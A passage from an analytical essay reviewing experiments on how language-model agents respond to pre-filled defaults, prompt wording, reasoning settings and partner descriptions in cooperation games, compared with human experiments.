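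It therefore makes sense to choose the default value before its wording. If the designer has reason to trust the value, permissive wording gives up some of its benefit. If the value comes from an old template, or from a seller who gains when agents accept it, permissive wording reduces the damage on average, but deleting the default is safer. The designer should also test the exact wording on the model that will be used, given how GPT-5.4 responded to 26.

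Following a default can help an agent. In *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges*, Cherep, Maes and Singh (2025) had models choose between baskets of prizes whose contents they could pay to reveal. In some rounds, the program first offered the basket with the most prizes as a default. Without that offer, GPT-4o mini earned about 143 points and Claude 3 Haiku 148, slightly less than the 150 expected from random choice, while GPT-4o earned 163. With the offer, these three models and o3-mini all averaged 179.5. We would expect identical averages if all four accepted the default every time. The models are old, but a well-chosen default made up for weaknesses in their play that had little to do with defaults.

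A designer also needs to know what the model does without a default. In the contribution game, Llama 3.3 had a net pull of 1.00 at 15 under the neutral wording. Since a probability can't exceed one, Llama must have almost never given 15 without the default. Net pull would be the same whether it had been giving 20 or 10. If it had been giving 20, four copies would have passed the threshold with room to spare, and the default would have saved them money but removed their margin for error. If it had been giving 10, they would have fallen short, and the default would have brought them up to the threshold.

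### Defaults against a model's own first choice, and shorter menus

A default might have little effect when it matches the number a model would have picked anyway. To check this, Montero-Porras and colleagues identified which of the values used as defaults had the highest probability in each model's choices without a default. They called a default an agreement case if it matched that value and a conflict case otherwise. In the resource game with neutral wording, mean net pull was about 0.59 for conflict cases and 0.25 for agreement cases. In the contribution game, the figures were 0.50 and 0.25.

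The direction is unsurprising, because a value that is already likely has less room to rise. The researchers were more puzzled that net pull in the agreement cases wasn't close to zero. Much of this comes from how they sorted the cases. GPT-5.4's agreement value in the resource game was 30, and its net pull there was 0.95, so it can't have chosen 30 more than about 5% of the time without a default. The other five tested values were no more likely than 30, so GPT-5.4 must have put at least 70% of its probability on numbers that never served as defaults. Calling 30 its first choice is therefore misleading. Llama's 15 in the contribution game has the same problem.

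Without those two cases, the average for agreement falls to 0.13 in the resource game and 0.09 in the contribution game. This fits the simpler explanation that a default has little effect when it matches what the model would have chosen anyway. The experiment does not show whether a contrary default affects a model less when the model strongly favours its first choice. Testing that would require grouping cases by the strength of that preference.

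Net pull fell in both conflict and agreement cases when the games allowed only 0, 15 and 30 instead of all 31 numbers. The researchers' explanation is that each of three options has some obvious rationale, while few of 31 do, so a model choosing among 31 has less reason to prefer any particular number to the suggested one.

Some of the fall in net pull may be arithmetic. A model choosing evenly among 31 numbers picks each with a probability of 0.03, so the net pull can be as high as 0.97. With three numbers, each starts at 0.33 and the net pull can't exceed 0.67. The comparison also presumably mixes different defaults, since 11, 18, 23 and 26 aren't on the short menu. Neither the conflict result nor the menu-size result could be confirmed with the measure that gives credit for moving closer to the default. Designers shouldn't yet count on a shorter menu to make agents more independent.

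### Does wording matter more than the model?

Montero-Porras and colleagues conclude that how strongly a default influences choices depends mainly on the wording around it rather than on the model, but their results only partly support this.

In both games, the strongest and weakest wordings differ by just under 0.3. Within each wording, results vary across models and default values, with a standard deviation of about 0.4 in the resource game and between 0.28 and 0.44 in the contribution game. Wording alone is therefore usually a poor predictor of whether a model followed the default.

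A more direct test uses each model's average net pull under each wording, which the researchers report in their supplement (28 averages per game). An analysis of variance divides the differences among these averages into parts due to the model, the wording, and models reacting differently to the same wording.

| Source of variation | Resource game | Contribution game |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 38% | 61% |
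| Wording | 33% | 11% |
| Different reactions to the same wording | 29% | 28% |

With seven models and only four sentences, there are more chances for differences between models. After adjusting for this, wording explains a larger share of the variation than the model does in the resource game, but the model still explains a much larger share in the contribution game. These shares are rough because some averages cover fewer default values than others, and a different choice of models or sentences would change them.

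Gemma 4 is a clear counterexample to the general claim. Its net pull in the contribution game was zero under all four wordings, while GPT-5.4 mini's stayed between 0.55 and 0.66, so no rewording brought the two models close together. In the resource game, by contrast, Qwen3.5's net pull rose from 0.00 under the permissive wording to 0.90 under the explicit one.

The type of game also matters, and a model that ignores defaults in one shared task may follow them in another. Under the neutral wording, GPT-5.4 had an average net pull of 0.63 in the resource game and 0.04 in the contribution game. Llama 3.3 showed the opposite pattern, with 0.35 in the resource game and 0.97 in the contribution game. The experiment can't show what causes these differences because the games vary in several ways, including whether players take or give and whether payoffs change smoothly or jump at a threshold.

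The researchers have stronger support for their narrower conclusion that testing a model with one prompt does not establish how susceptible it is to defaults. Someone who tested Qwen3.5 only with the permissive sentence would have concluded that it was immune to defaults in the resource game.

### Reasoning, and models from other developers

The researchers turned off reasoning in the GPT models because hidden intermediate steps would have altered the probabilities they were measuring. They also left out Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini because their method needs token probabilities, which those models don't expose. Deployed agents often reason before they act, and many run on Claude or Gemini.

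A shopping experiment covers both gaps, though it involves no shared resource. In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026) sent 3,600 agents to a simulated online grocery to buy one of two products in each of six categories. For a third of the agents, the page opened with one product in each pair already selected. Half of these agents saw one set of products preselected and half saw the other, so agents unaffected by defaults would buy the preselected product 50% of the time on average.

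| Model | Kept the default, reasoning off | Kept the default, high reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 84% | 73% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 89% | 88% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 84% | 48% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 93% | 88% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 99% |
| All six | 92% | 86% |

Reasoning eliminated the default's effect on Gemini 3.5 Flash and made GPT-5.4 somewhat less likely to keep the default, but it barely affected three of the others. The change in the Claude models may have been small partly because they could still work step by step with reasoning off. In a letter-counting test, they usually spelled out the word in their visible answers even with that setting. Montero-Porras and colleagues prevented such visible work by asking for only a number.

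*AI Agents Are Sensitive to Nudges* (Cherep et al., 2026), the published version of the basket study, similarly found that recent reasoning models sometimes responded less to nudges, but this effect was inconsistent and required considerable computation.

These results don't settle how reasoning would affect choices in the two social dilemmas. A shopper who keeps the preselected milk gives up little, while a player who keeps a default of 23 in the resource game may give up a lot, and so has more to gain by reasoning about it. But if reasoning also makes agents better at noticing how much they gain by taking more while the others keep to 11, it could remove the benefit of a cooperative default along with the harm of an exploitative one.

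### From one choice to a group

Montero-Porras and colleagues did not observe groups, so any group outcome has to be inferred from choices that models made alone. For example, in the contribution game with neutral wording, GPT-5.4 mini had an average net pull of 0.94 across defaults of 15 and 30. If four copies each keep a default of 15 with that probability, they have a 78% chance of reaching the target by the earlier calculation. This assumes that the copies decide independently, but an agent that has seen the others' contributions may change its own.

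Experiments with repeated interaction suggest that such inferences can be badly wrong. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had models play a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with the same strategic persona written in either a plain or a descriptive style. Against four scripted opponents, changing the style shifted GPT-5.2's cooperation rate by 27 percentage points on average. When two copies of GPT-5.2 played each other, the rate shifted by 75 points, from 98% to 23%. Interaction also increased the effect for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but reduced it by about 9 points for DeepSeek V3.2.

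A likely reason for the magnification is that two language models can respond to each other, so a small initial difference can grow over ten rounds. Among the scripted opponents, only the one that copies the agent's previous move responds to what the agent does. The experiment varied a persona rather than a pre-filled number, but the same problem applies to net pull, because a modest effect on one agent could become a large effect on a group, or fade.

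No published experiment appears to have shown agents a pre-filled value and then had them play one another repeatedly. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) is probably the closest, though it uses "default" to mean a contribution that a model keeps making even when the stakes change. Six players start with 40 units each and put 0, 2 or 4 into a shared pool in each of ten rounds, seeing everyone's contributions after every round. If the pool ends below 120, all players lose their remaining units with probability *p*. If every player gives 2 each round, the group just meets the target and each player keeps 20 units. If nobody gives anything, each player keeps 40(1 − *p*) on average, so meeting the target is better for the group only when *p* is above one half.

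Four of the five models gave roughly the equal share at every positive level of risk when playing with copies of themselves. At *p* = 0.1, they kept about 20 units each, although they could have expected 36 by giving nothing. Several models correctly identified the higher-paying strategy when asked separately, but still contributed as before. The prompt hints at the equal split twice, so it may act partly as an unlabelled default. Replacing moral language with neutral wording made little difference. Telling each agent that only its own cash mattered reduced most models' contributions at zero risk, but only GPT-5.6 Luna then gave little at low risk and the equal share at high risk.

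The best-response players in the earlier calculations would abandon a bad starting value within a few turns. These models seem much slower to do so, which suggests that a pre-filled value, good or bad, could last in repeated play. But a model may keep a number it settled on by itself longer than one supplied by an interface, especially if a change of wording is enough to make it drop the supplied number.

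Huynh and colleagues also mixed different models in one group, and their results match the earlier calculation about leaving a margin. When everyone else gave exactly the equal share, a single partner that stopped contributing in the last round often made the group miss its target. Groups that had been giving more than necessary could still reach the target.

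## How people respond to defaults, and where agents differ

People have played repeated games with pre-filled values, including the resource game that the seven language models played only once. Their results show what can happen to a default's influence after the first choice. Agents may behave differently, partly because some of the reasons people keep defaults may not apply to a language model.

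### Why people keep defaults

The simplest reason people keep defaults is that it saves them the effort of comparing alternatives, and often a few clicks. A model that has to reply with a number must write one whether or not it keeps the default, so keeping it saves no writing. An agent operating a web page does save some actions. In the basket task of Cherep et al., an agent that accepts the default can finish in one step instead of as many as twelve. But Gemini 2.5 Pro cost about three times as much to run in that task when it saw a default, possibly because it did extra reasoning to evaluate the offer.

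People may also take a default as advice because they assume whoever set it had a reason. This explanation carries over to language models more easily than the others. Developers train models to follow instructions, and a default often arrives in the same text as the instructions, so a model could treat the default as a recommendation or even as part of its task.

People may also use a default as a reference point for measuring gains and losses. They tend to weigh losses more heavily than gains of the same size, so giving up the default can feel like a bad trade even when the alternative is just as good. A language model has nothing of its own to lose by switching, but it was trained on text written by people who think this way and could reproduce the pattern.

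Defaults may also work through anchoring, in which people start from the number they see and adjust too little. Anchored choices should often fall between the default and what the person would otherwise have picked. GPT-5.1 almost always chose exactly 26 under every wording, which looks more like following advice, though the cause may differ between models.

### The dispute over the human evidence

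Montero-Porras and colleagues describe defaults as among the most robust ways of influencing choices, citing a 2019 meta-analysis (a study that pools results from many others) by Jachimowicz and colleagues. In an earlier paper, *From self-interest to collective action* (2025), Montero-Porras, Suchon and colleagues are less confident. They cite a 2022 meta-analysis by Mertens and colleagues, in which changes to the structure of a choice, such as defaults, often had larger effects than extra information or assistance. But they add that a reanalysis that adjusted for publication bias found no evidence that nudges work. This bias arises because studies that find an effect are more likely to be published.

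The reanalysis covers nudges in general, so it does not show that defaults have no effect. It is a good reason to discount averages from the published literature and give more weight to single experiments whose hypotheses and sample sizes the researchers registered in advance. The human version of the resource game is one of these, although the researchers departed from their plan in some respects and list the changes.

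### The resource game with 412 people

Montero-Porras and colleagues recruited participants online in 2023 and put them in fixed groups of four for ten rounds. The payoff formula was the same as in the language-model version, and people could take between 1 and 30 tokens. They first had to pass a comprehension test. They saw the group's previous total each round and could use an on-screen calculator to try out combinations of choices.

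Some groups saw "Your extraction this round: 11" for the first five rounds, and others saw 23. Players could change the number by clicking a button and picking another from a drop-down menu. In the last five rounds there was no default, and everyone had to choose a number. A control group chose without a default throughout. The table shows the average number of tokens each person took. The first-round figures come from the supplement to the later study of language models.

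| | Default of 11 | No default | Default of 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 156 | 100 | 156 |
| Round 1 | 12.9 | 14.4 | 19.8 |
| Rounds 1–5 | 15.1 | 15.9 | 18.8 |
| Rounds 6–10, after removal | 16.3 | 16.7 | 16.9 |

The exploitative default (23) raised extraction for as long as people saw it, while the cooperative default (11) lowered it for only the first two or three rounds, depending on the analysis. Over five rounds, the exploitative default moved average extraction about 40% of the way from the control group's level to 23, and the cooperative default moved it about 16% of the way to 11.

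The difference is larger when measured in earnings. If every group had taken the average amounts in the table for rounds 1–5, a group would have earned about 45.1 per round without a default, 47.7 with a default of 11, and 31.7 with a default of 23. The good default would therefore have raised earnings by about 6%, and the bad one would have cut them by about 30%. Actual earnings would be somewhat lower in all three cases because group totals varied. The bad default has the larger effect because the payoff curve is nearly flat around the optimum and steep at higher totals.

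Payoffs help explain why the cooperative default faded. When the other three players each take 15.1, the best response is about 23, so anyone who works this out will want to take more. When they each take 18.8, the best response is about 18, so players have little reason to change much. Conditional cooperation may also have contributed. According to *When Lone Wolf Defectors Undermine the Power of the Opt-Out Default*, about 62% of people adjust what they give to what others give, but by less than one for one, and about 19% free-ride. Cooperation therefore tends to decay even in groups that start well.

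But payoffs can't explain how far the average fell in the groups that had a default of 23 once that default disappeared. Best responses would have brought it to about 18.4, but it fell to 16.9, close to the control group's average. The default seems to have been suppressing some restraint that people were willing to show. Neither default left a detectable habit, since the three groups did not differ significantly in the last five rounds.

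#### Who responded to which default

Before the game, each participant made six decisions about dividing money with a stranger. From these decisions, the researchers classified about two-thirds of participants as cooperative or altruistic and one-third as individualistic or competitive. Under the default of 23, the cooperative or altruistic people took significantly more than similar people in the control group. Under the default of 11, the individualistic or competitive people took less than similar people in the control group, mostly in the first three rounds. The cooperative or altruistic people also took slightly less under that default, 14.5 compared with 15.4 in the control group.

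A default could therefore change the choices of people who would otherwise have chosen something far from it. Similarly, net pull in the models was higher when the default conflicted with the model's leading choice. The result for selfish people is the less certain of the two results because the control group included only 25 of them.

*Defaults* (Montero-Porras, Suchon and colleagues, 2024), a preprint of the same experiment, also compares people by their attitude to risk. Those who had picked safer gambles stayed closer to both defaults. They averaged 14.6 tokens under the default of 11 and 19.2 under the default of 23, while those who had picked riskier gambles averaged 16.4 and 17.9. This would make sense if people see the default as the safe option, even though 23 is dangerous for the group in this game.

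People were also poor judges of how defaults affected them. Of the 312 who saw a default, 161 said it had not affected them, but as a group these 161 took less than the control group when the default was 11 and more when it was 23.

### Defaults in games about contributing

According to Montero-Porras and colleagues, public-good experiments by Altmann and Falk (2009) and by Cappelletti and colleagues (2014) show that cooperative defaults raise contributions, particularly among people who score low on cognitive reflection, the habit of checking an intuitive answer before giving it. Cappelletti and colleagues also found that fewer people chose the default contribution after the default was removed, which is consistent with the resource experiment.

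Liu and Riyanto (2017) found weaker and less consistent default effects in threshold games than in linear ones, where each extra unit contributed adds the same amount to the group's return. But even a weak effect on contributions can greatly change the outcome. In the threshold game from earlier, four players who give 14 each instead of 15 earn 3.6 instead of 35. Bynum and colleagues (2016) found that groups that had to reach a target to avoid a collective loss failed more often when the default contribution was zero.

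Fosgaard and Piovesan (2015) used defaults that covered a whole strategy in *Nudge for (the Public) Good*. Their decision screen showed numbers that fitted either a free-rider, who gives nothing, or a perfect conditional cooperator, who matches what the others give. The vast majority of players did not adopt the numbers, but the default still influenced their stated strategies. A measure that counts only exact matches, such as net pull, would have missed most of this effect.

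The influence also lasted into a later repeated game with no default. Players who had seen the free-rider numbers cooperated significantly less than those who had seen the conditional cooperator's. In the resource experiment, by contrast, the effects disappeared when the defaults were removed. A strategy is a rule for responding to other players, whereas 11 and 23 are only amounts, so a strategy may be easier to carry into a new game. Because the experiment compared two defaults with each other, it does not show which of them changed later behaviour.

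### Models and people at the same default values

The supplement to the October 2026 study compares the seven language models with people's first-round choices. It measures how far the average choice moved towards the default, as a fraction of the distance from the average without a default:

shift ratio = (average with default − average without) / (default − average without).

A ratio of 0 means the average did not move, 1 means it moved to the default, and more than 1 means it moved past the default.

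| Default | People: change in tokens | People: shift ratio | Models: change in tokens | Models: shift ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | −1.50 | 0.44 | −5.51 | 1.10 |
| 23 | +5.38 | 0.63 | +3.34 | 0.59 |

People moved further towards the exploitative default (23), while the models moved further towards the cooperative one (11). The models responded much more strongly than people to 11 and about as strongly to 23, so on this evidence it would be wrong to say that models are more susceptible to defaults in general.

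The ratio of 1.10 is an average of seven ratios, so one or two models with high ratios could raise it above 1 even if the others stopped short of the default. For example, a model that takes 13 tokens without a default and 9 with a default of 11 has a ratio of 2, although it moved by only four tokens. The averages also hide the large differences between models described in the previous section.

The two groups also faced somewhat different tasks. People knew they would play ten rounds with the same partners, which gave them a reason to start with restraint, while each model made a single choice. People saw only the number and its label, but the models also read a sentence about the number, and small changes to that sentence had large effects. The comparison can be used to check broad claims about models and people, but it can't support a precise estimate of the gap between them.

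### Choosing baskets

Cherep et al. compared models with people more closely, using data from an existing human experiment with the same basket task. The task uses a table with a row for each type of prize, labeled with its point value, and a column for each basket. Each cell contains the number of prizes of that type in that basket, but is hidden until the player reveals it. The player chooses one basket and scores its value minus 2 points for each cell revealed.

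People picked the basket with the most prizes 51% of the time when it wasn't offered as the default and 88% of the time when it was. When it was the default, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku and o3-mini picked it every time, and GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-5 mini picked it 99% of the time. Without the default, most of these models picked it about as often as people did.

In a 2025 preprint, Cherep and colleagues tested eight models, none newer than o3-mini, and concluded that language-model agents are hypersensitive to nudges. The published version added six newer models. Five of them (GPT-5, o3, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash) did not differ significantly from people in how often they chose the default. The preprint's conclusion is therefore too broad for models that reason before acting, although the newer models in the study are no longer the latest.

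The same model could respond differently to defaults depending on how much it reasoned. GPT-5 took the default 99% of the time at its minimal reasoning setting. At the medium setting, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet all took it less often than people did. For GPT-5, the low setting cost nearly 30 times as much as the minimal one, and the medium setting more than 100 times as much. An operator who turns reasoning down to save money may also make an agent more likely to accept an interface's defaults.

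The default basket was usually a good choice, and people's average score rose from 161 to 175 when they saw it. The four models that always accepted it scored about as well, so human behaviour isn't a standard of good play here. But we can't tell from their scores whether these models would have rejected a harmful default.

In one part of the experiment, the program suggested a random basket and revealed one of its high-value cells for free. People took the suggestion 35% of the time when it came before they had made a choice and 25% of the time when it came after. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning took 64% of the early suggestions and 13% of the late ones. The timing did not change how good the basket was, so a player that only weighed the information should not have responded so differently. The model seems to have been deferring to whatever came first more than judging whether the advice was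 good. With more reasoning, the gap between early and late suggestions shrank to about the human level.

### Shopping with and without reasoning

Halimeh and colleagues adapted their simulated grocery from a human experiment by Ingendahl and colleagues (2021), who found that preselected products influenced people too. Halimeh and colleagues report that the agents responded more strongly than the people had.

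Agents' lack of preferences could explain some of that difference. Agents were told to buy their preferred products for a meal with friends, but the prompt had no information about anyone's tastes. A person who dislikes one kind of bread has a reason to override the default, while an agent without any relevant information may have none. In the resource game, however, the prompt includes the payoffs, so an agent that keeps a bad default is ignoring information it has.

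Reasoning also affected the agents more clearly than a comparable trait affected people. Ingendahl and colleagues measured how much participants enjoyed effortful thinking. Those who enjoyed it less were slightly more likely to follow the default, but the results were weak and inconsistent overall. For agents, high reasoning roughly halved the odds of keeping the default. Halimeh and colleagues are rightly cautious about this parallel, since switching on a model's reasoning is different from comparing people with different habits of thought.

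A third of the agents in the grocery experiment saw one product in each pair labelled as having the highest customer satisfaction. They chose that product about 96% of the time with reasoning off and 98% with high reasoning. The increase was larger for GPT-5.4 mini, from 91% to 99%. The researchers treat the label as another nudge and conclude that reasoning redirects an agent's susceptibility to nudges instead of removing it. But a satisfaction rating is evidence about quality, so a careful shopper who knows nothing else about two cartons of milk should probably follow it.

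In a group of agents, a default could spread indirectly if reasoning makes agents less responsive to a pre-filled value but more responsive to what others chose. Agents that reason little might accept the default first, and agents that reason more might then copy them. Nobody appears to have tested this, and the grocery experiment represented customers only by a label on a page.

### Similar group averages from different individual choices

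Even when a group of agents cooperates about as much as a group of people, its members may be making their choices differently. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) used LLM agents to repeat a large human experiment in which players played a version of the prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours in a network. In each round, a player either cooperated with all their neighbours or defected against all of them. If two neighbours both cooperated, each earned 7. If only one cooperated, the defector earned 10 and the cooperator earned nothing. If both defected, neither earned anything.

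One network was a lattice of 625 players with four neighbours each, and the other had 604 players with between 2 and 16 neighbours each. Each network also had a version in which the connections changed at random every round. The researchers tried nine open-weight models on the fixed lattice and continued with a Llama 4 model because its cooperation level was closest to the human level. The table compares how often players cooperated and gives the standard deviation between individuals.

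| Network | People: average | People: spread | Llama 4: average | Llama 4: spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lattice, fixed | 36.8% | 17.0 points | 29.1% | 6.9 points |
| Varied, fixed | 40.5% | 15.8 points | 31.4% | 14.8 points |
| Lattice, changing | 29.2% | 20.9 points | 23.8% | 4.7 points |
| Varied, changing | 32.2% | 20.9 points | 36.1% | 8.9 points |

In both the human and simulated groups, cooperation fell early and then levelled off, and the shape of the fixed network made little difference. The averages were similar but not identical, and the choice of model made a match more likely. The other models produced very different levels of cooperation, so the result does not show that language models in general cooperate like people.

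The individual choices matched less well. In three of the four settings, the agents were much more alike than the people were. Giving the agents different sampling temperatures, which control how random a model's replies are, did not make their choices more varied on the fixed lattice. The agents also responded differently to their neighbours. People's chance of cooperating changed roughly linearly with the number of neighbours who had cooperated in the previous round, and the line differed depending on whether they had cooperated or defected themselves. The agents' responses were often steeper, and for agents on the fixed lattice that had just defected, the relationship ran in the opposite direction. Replacing a fifth of the agents with players that chose at random brought some measures closer to the human ones but did not remove the differences in how agents responded to their neighbours.

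This experiment had no defaults, but its results suggest caution in using human data to predict how a default will affect a group of agents. Two populations with the same average extraction can have very different group outcomes. Suppose that half the players in the resource game take 11 tokens and half take 23, for an average of 17. If every group contains two players of each kind, it takes 68 tokens and earns 40.8. If each group instead consists of four copies that choose alike, half of the groups earn 52.8 and the other half earn nothing, for an average of 26.4. A designer who checked only that the agents' average extraction matched the human figure would miss this difference.

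## How cooperative models are before anyone configures them

Even before anyone configures them, models differ widely in how much they cooperate, as in the network experiment. Researchers usually measure this by having a model play a game many times, with a neutral prompt and no assigned personality, and counting how often it cooperates.

### What goes into a neutral prompt

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) uses a minimal prompt and no system prompt. The model reads the rules, the history of earlier rounds and a request for its next choice. The options are letters such as J and F, because the words "cooperate" and "defect" might sway the model, and the program varies the letters and their order.

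Even Affonso's prompt involves choices. It announces that the game will last ten rounds, which gives a player who plans ahead a reason to defect in the tenth. It also states no goal, so the model has to rely on its training for one. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead told every model to maximise its own points. In its one-shot social dilemmas, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash almost always defected. With Affonso's prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 cooperated 69% of the time.

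The goal can't explain that whole gap, because Affonso's games were also repeated. But a stated goal can matter a lot by itself. In the zero-risk version of Huynh and colleagues' game, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave 18 of its 40 units under a neutrally worded prompt, but only 0.3 when they added the selfish goal.

Neither a prompt that leaves out the goal nor one that states a selfish goal is obviously neutral. The first shows what goal the model falls back on from training, while the second mostly tests whether the model can pursue a selfish goal competently. Deployed agents are somewhere between the two, because they usually have a goal from their principal but no instructions about other agents.

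### Current models

The 25 models Affonso tested cooperated between 1.5% and 71.5% of the time. Each rate is an average over ten games, including a prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as Nadia and Viktor's. The table lists some of the models and how often each cooperated right after its partner cooperated and right after its partner defected.

| Model | Overall | After partner cooperated | After partner defected |
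|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5% | 92.8% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.2% | 77.5% | 2.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.4% | 64.8% | 4.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 39.8% | 68.5% | 5.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.7% | 62.8% | 0.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 19.9% | 14.3% | 22.2% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5% | 2.1% | 1.0% |

Most of these models reciprocate, so their overall cooperation rate depends heavily on who they play against. After the first round, the other player had just cooperated in 72% of Claude Opus 4.6's turns and 50% of Claude Haiku 4.5's. If Haiku had faced the same mix of moves as Opus and responded to each as before, its cooperation rate after the first round would have risen from about 37% to 51%, closing nearly half of the gap between them.

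The mixes of partners differed because nine of the more capable models, including Opus, played only against scripted strategies, while the other 16 also played against one another. My recalculation is rough because some scripted partners react to what the model does, but it gives reason to doubt Affonso's suggestion that Anthropic's larger models are much more cooperative than its small ones. GPT-5 Nano's low cooperation rate is better supported, because the model hardly ever cooperated even with partners that had just cooperated.

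Comparisons among the 16 are fairer, and they show large changes between generations. Google's Flash models rose from 8.3% (Gemini 2.0) to 28.5% (2.5) and then 56.8% (3). OpenAI's Mini models fell from 50.3% (GPT-4o) to 38.5% (GPT-4.1) and then 6.3% (GPT-5). An operator who upgrades a model without changing its configuration may therefore get an agent that treats others quite differently.

The partner's behaviour mattered even more in a 20-round prisoner's dilemma. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (de Melo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 play against scripted partners. Half of the partners were generous, always rewarding cooperation and often forgiving defection. The other half were extortionate, cooperating just enough to keep the model cooperating. The models cooperated 91% of the time with generous partners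 and 18% with extortionate ones, so each model's overall average, between 52% and 57%, mostly reflects the even split between the two types.

In the last round with generous partners, Claude always cooperated, GPT-5.2 always defected, and Gemini 3 always cooperated if the prompt had given the partner a reputation for cooperating. In Affonso's games, Gemini 3 Pro's cooperation fell from 54% in round nine to zero in round ten. Affonso describes such patterns as "strategic personalities", but one sentence about the partner's reputation may be enough to change Gemini's. Claude's pattern is steadier, though Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 cooperated in only 57–59% of final rounds in Affonso's games.

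*Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) also reports a cooperative bias in 10 of 12 model-prompt combinations across four recent models.

These studies follow earlier work on older models. Akata and colleagues, whose prompt format Affonso adopted, found that GPT-4 was unforgiving in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. After the other player defected once, it defected from then on. *Nicer Than Humans*, by Fontana and colleagues, found instead that earlier models were especially forgiving compared with people, according to Tewolde and colleagues' summary. Most of Affonso's models are closer to Akata's GPT-4, since 20 of the 25 cooperated less than 9% of the time after a defection.

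### Reasoning as a default

Whether a model reasons before it answers is also a setting, and many principals never look at it. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) tested the effect of reasoning with a one-shot public-goods game. Each of four players has 100 points and either keeps them or puts them into a pot, which the program doubles and divides equally among all four. A player who contributes gets back only 50 of those points, but if everyone contributes, each player ends up with 200.

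GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 trials when it answered directly. When Li and Shirado made it write out reasoning steps first, the rate fell by about 60% at five or six steps and was 33% at 15 steps. Asking the model to reflect on its answer and respond again cut contributions by 58%.

The reflection result is weaker evidence than the written reasoning. A model may take a request to reconsider as a hint that its answer was wrong, and since nearly every first answer is to contribute, almost any change lowers the contribution rate. The written reasoning has a problem too. In one example, the model's steps included "ensure self-interest", a goal that the prompt had not given it.

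Li and Shirado also compared ordinary models with reasoning models from the same developers, running each 100 times per game.

| Ordinary model → reasoning version | Prisoner's dilemma: cooperated | Public-goods game: contributed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 95 → 16 | 96 → 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 96 → 3 | 100 → 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 → R1 | 3 → 0 | 23 → 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet → same model, extended thinking | 100 → 96 | 99 → 93 |

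Only the Claude row compares the same model with reasoning on and off, and it shows the smallest change apart from a DeepSeek model that was already defecting. The other rows compare models that also differ in training, so their large drops in cooperation may not come from reasoning itself.

In groups, the reasoning models did well at their partners' expense. Over ten rounds, groups of four GPT-4o agents gained 3,932 points on average, while groups of four o1 agents gained 740. These figures appear to be the group's total gain over what its members would have had if they had all contributed nothing, with a maximum of 4,000. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o, whose contributions then fell. In groups with two of each, the share of players contributing started at 57.5% and ended below 50%.

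Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues found a similar split in a 2025 public-goods experiment with seven models, in which OpenAI's o1 reasoning models often defected and ordinary models mostly cooperated. Later results are much less clear. In Affonso's repeated games, Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39.8% of the time without reasoning and 39.3% with it, and Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5% of the time without reasoning and 26.5% with it. DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1, cooperated slightly more than V3. In the one-shot games of Tewolde and colleagues, Gemini 3 Flash defected with or without reasoning, but it had been told to maximise its own points, which left little cooperation for reasoning to reduce.

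The length of the game could explain much of this. A model that works through the payoffs has reason to defect in a one-shot dilemma, but in a repeated game it may also find that cooperating now leads others to cooperate later. Li and Shirado's repeated game doesn't contradict this explanation, because they never told the models that it would repeat. I don't expect the reasoning setting to have one predictable effect on cooperation, so an operator who changes it should check how the agent treats others afterwards.

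### Being told that the other player is a copy

An agent's starting conditions also include any description of the other player in its prompt. In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) varied only this description. Two models played 20 rounds, each receiving 10 points per round and putting any number of them into a shared pool. The program multiplied the pool by 1.6 and split it evenly, so each contributed point returned 0.8 points to each player. In one condition, the prompt described the opponent as "another AI agent". In the other, it falsely identified the opponent by the model's own name. GPT-4o was actually playing Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick was playing Qwen3.

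Long and Teplica ran 100 games for each combination of neutral, collective and selfish instructions. They then repeated the experiment with reworded prompts, no reminder each round of who the opponent was, and no request for reasoning. The table shows how many more points per round, on average, a model contributed when told that it was playing itself. The first number in each cell is from the original experiment and the second is from the repeat.

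| Model | Both neutral | Both told to favour the group | Both told to favour themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +0.5 / +0.3 | −2.3 / −0.5 | +3.0 / +0.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.5 / +0.2 | −0.4 / −0.3 | +3.3 / +0.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | +0.2 / −0.2 | −1.1 / +0.4 | +2.0 / −0.5 |
| Qwen3 | +0.1 / −0.4 | −2.8 / −0.1 | +2.6 / −0.6 |

The largest difference in any combination was about 4 points out of 10, but with neutral instructions the difference was never much more than half a point. The near-copy argument from earlier predicts that a player will cooperate more with itself. In the original version, the selfish pairs fit that prediction, but the group-minded pairs did the opposite. Most of the large effects nearly disappeared in the reworded version.

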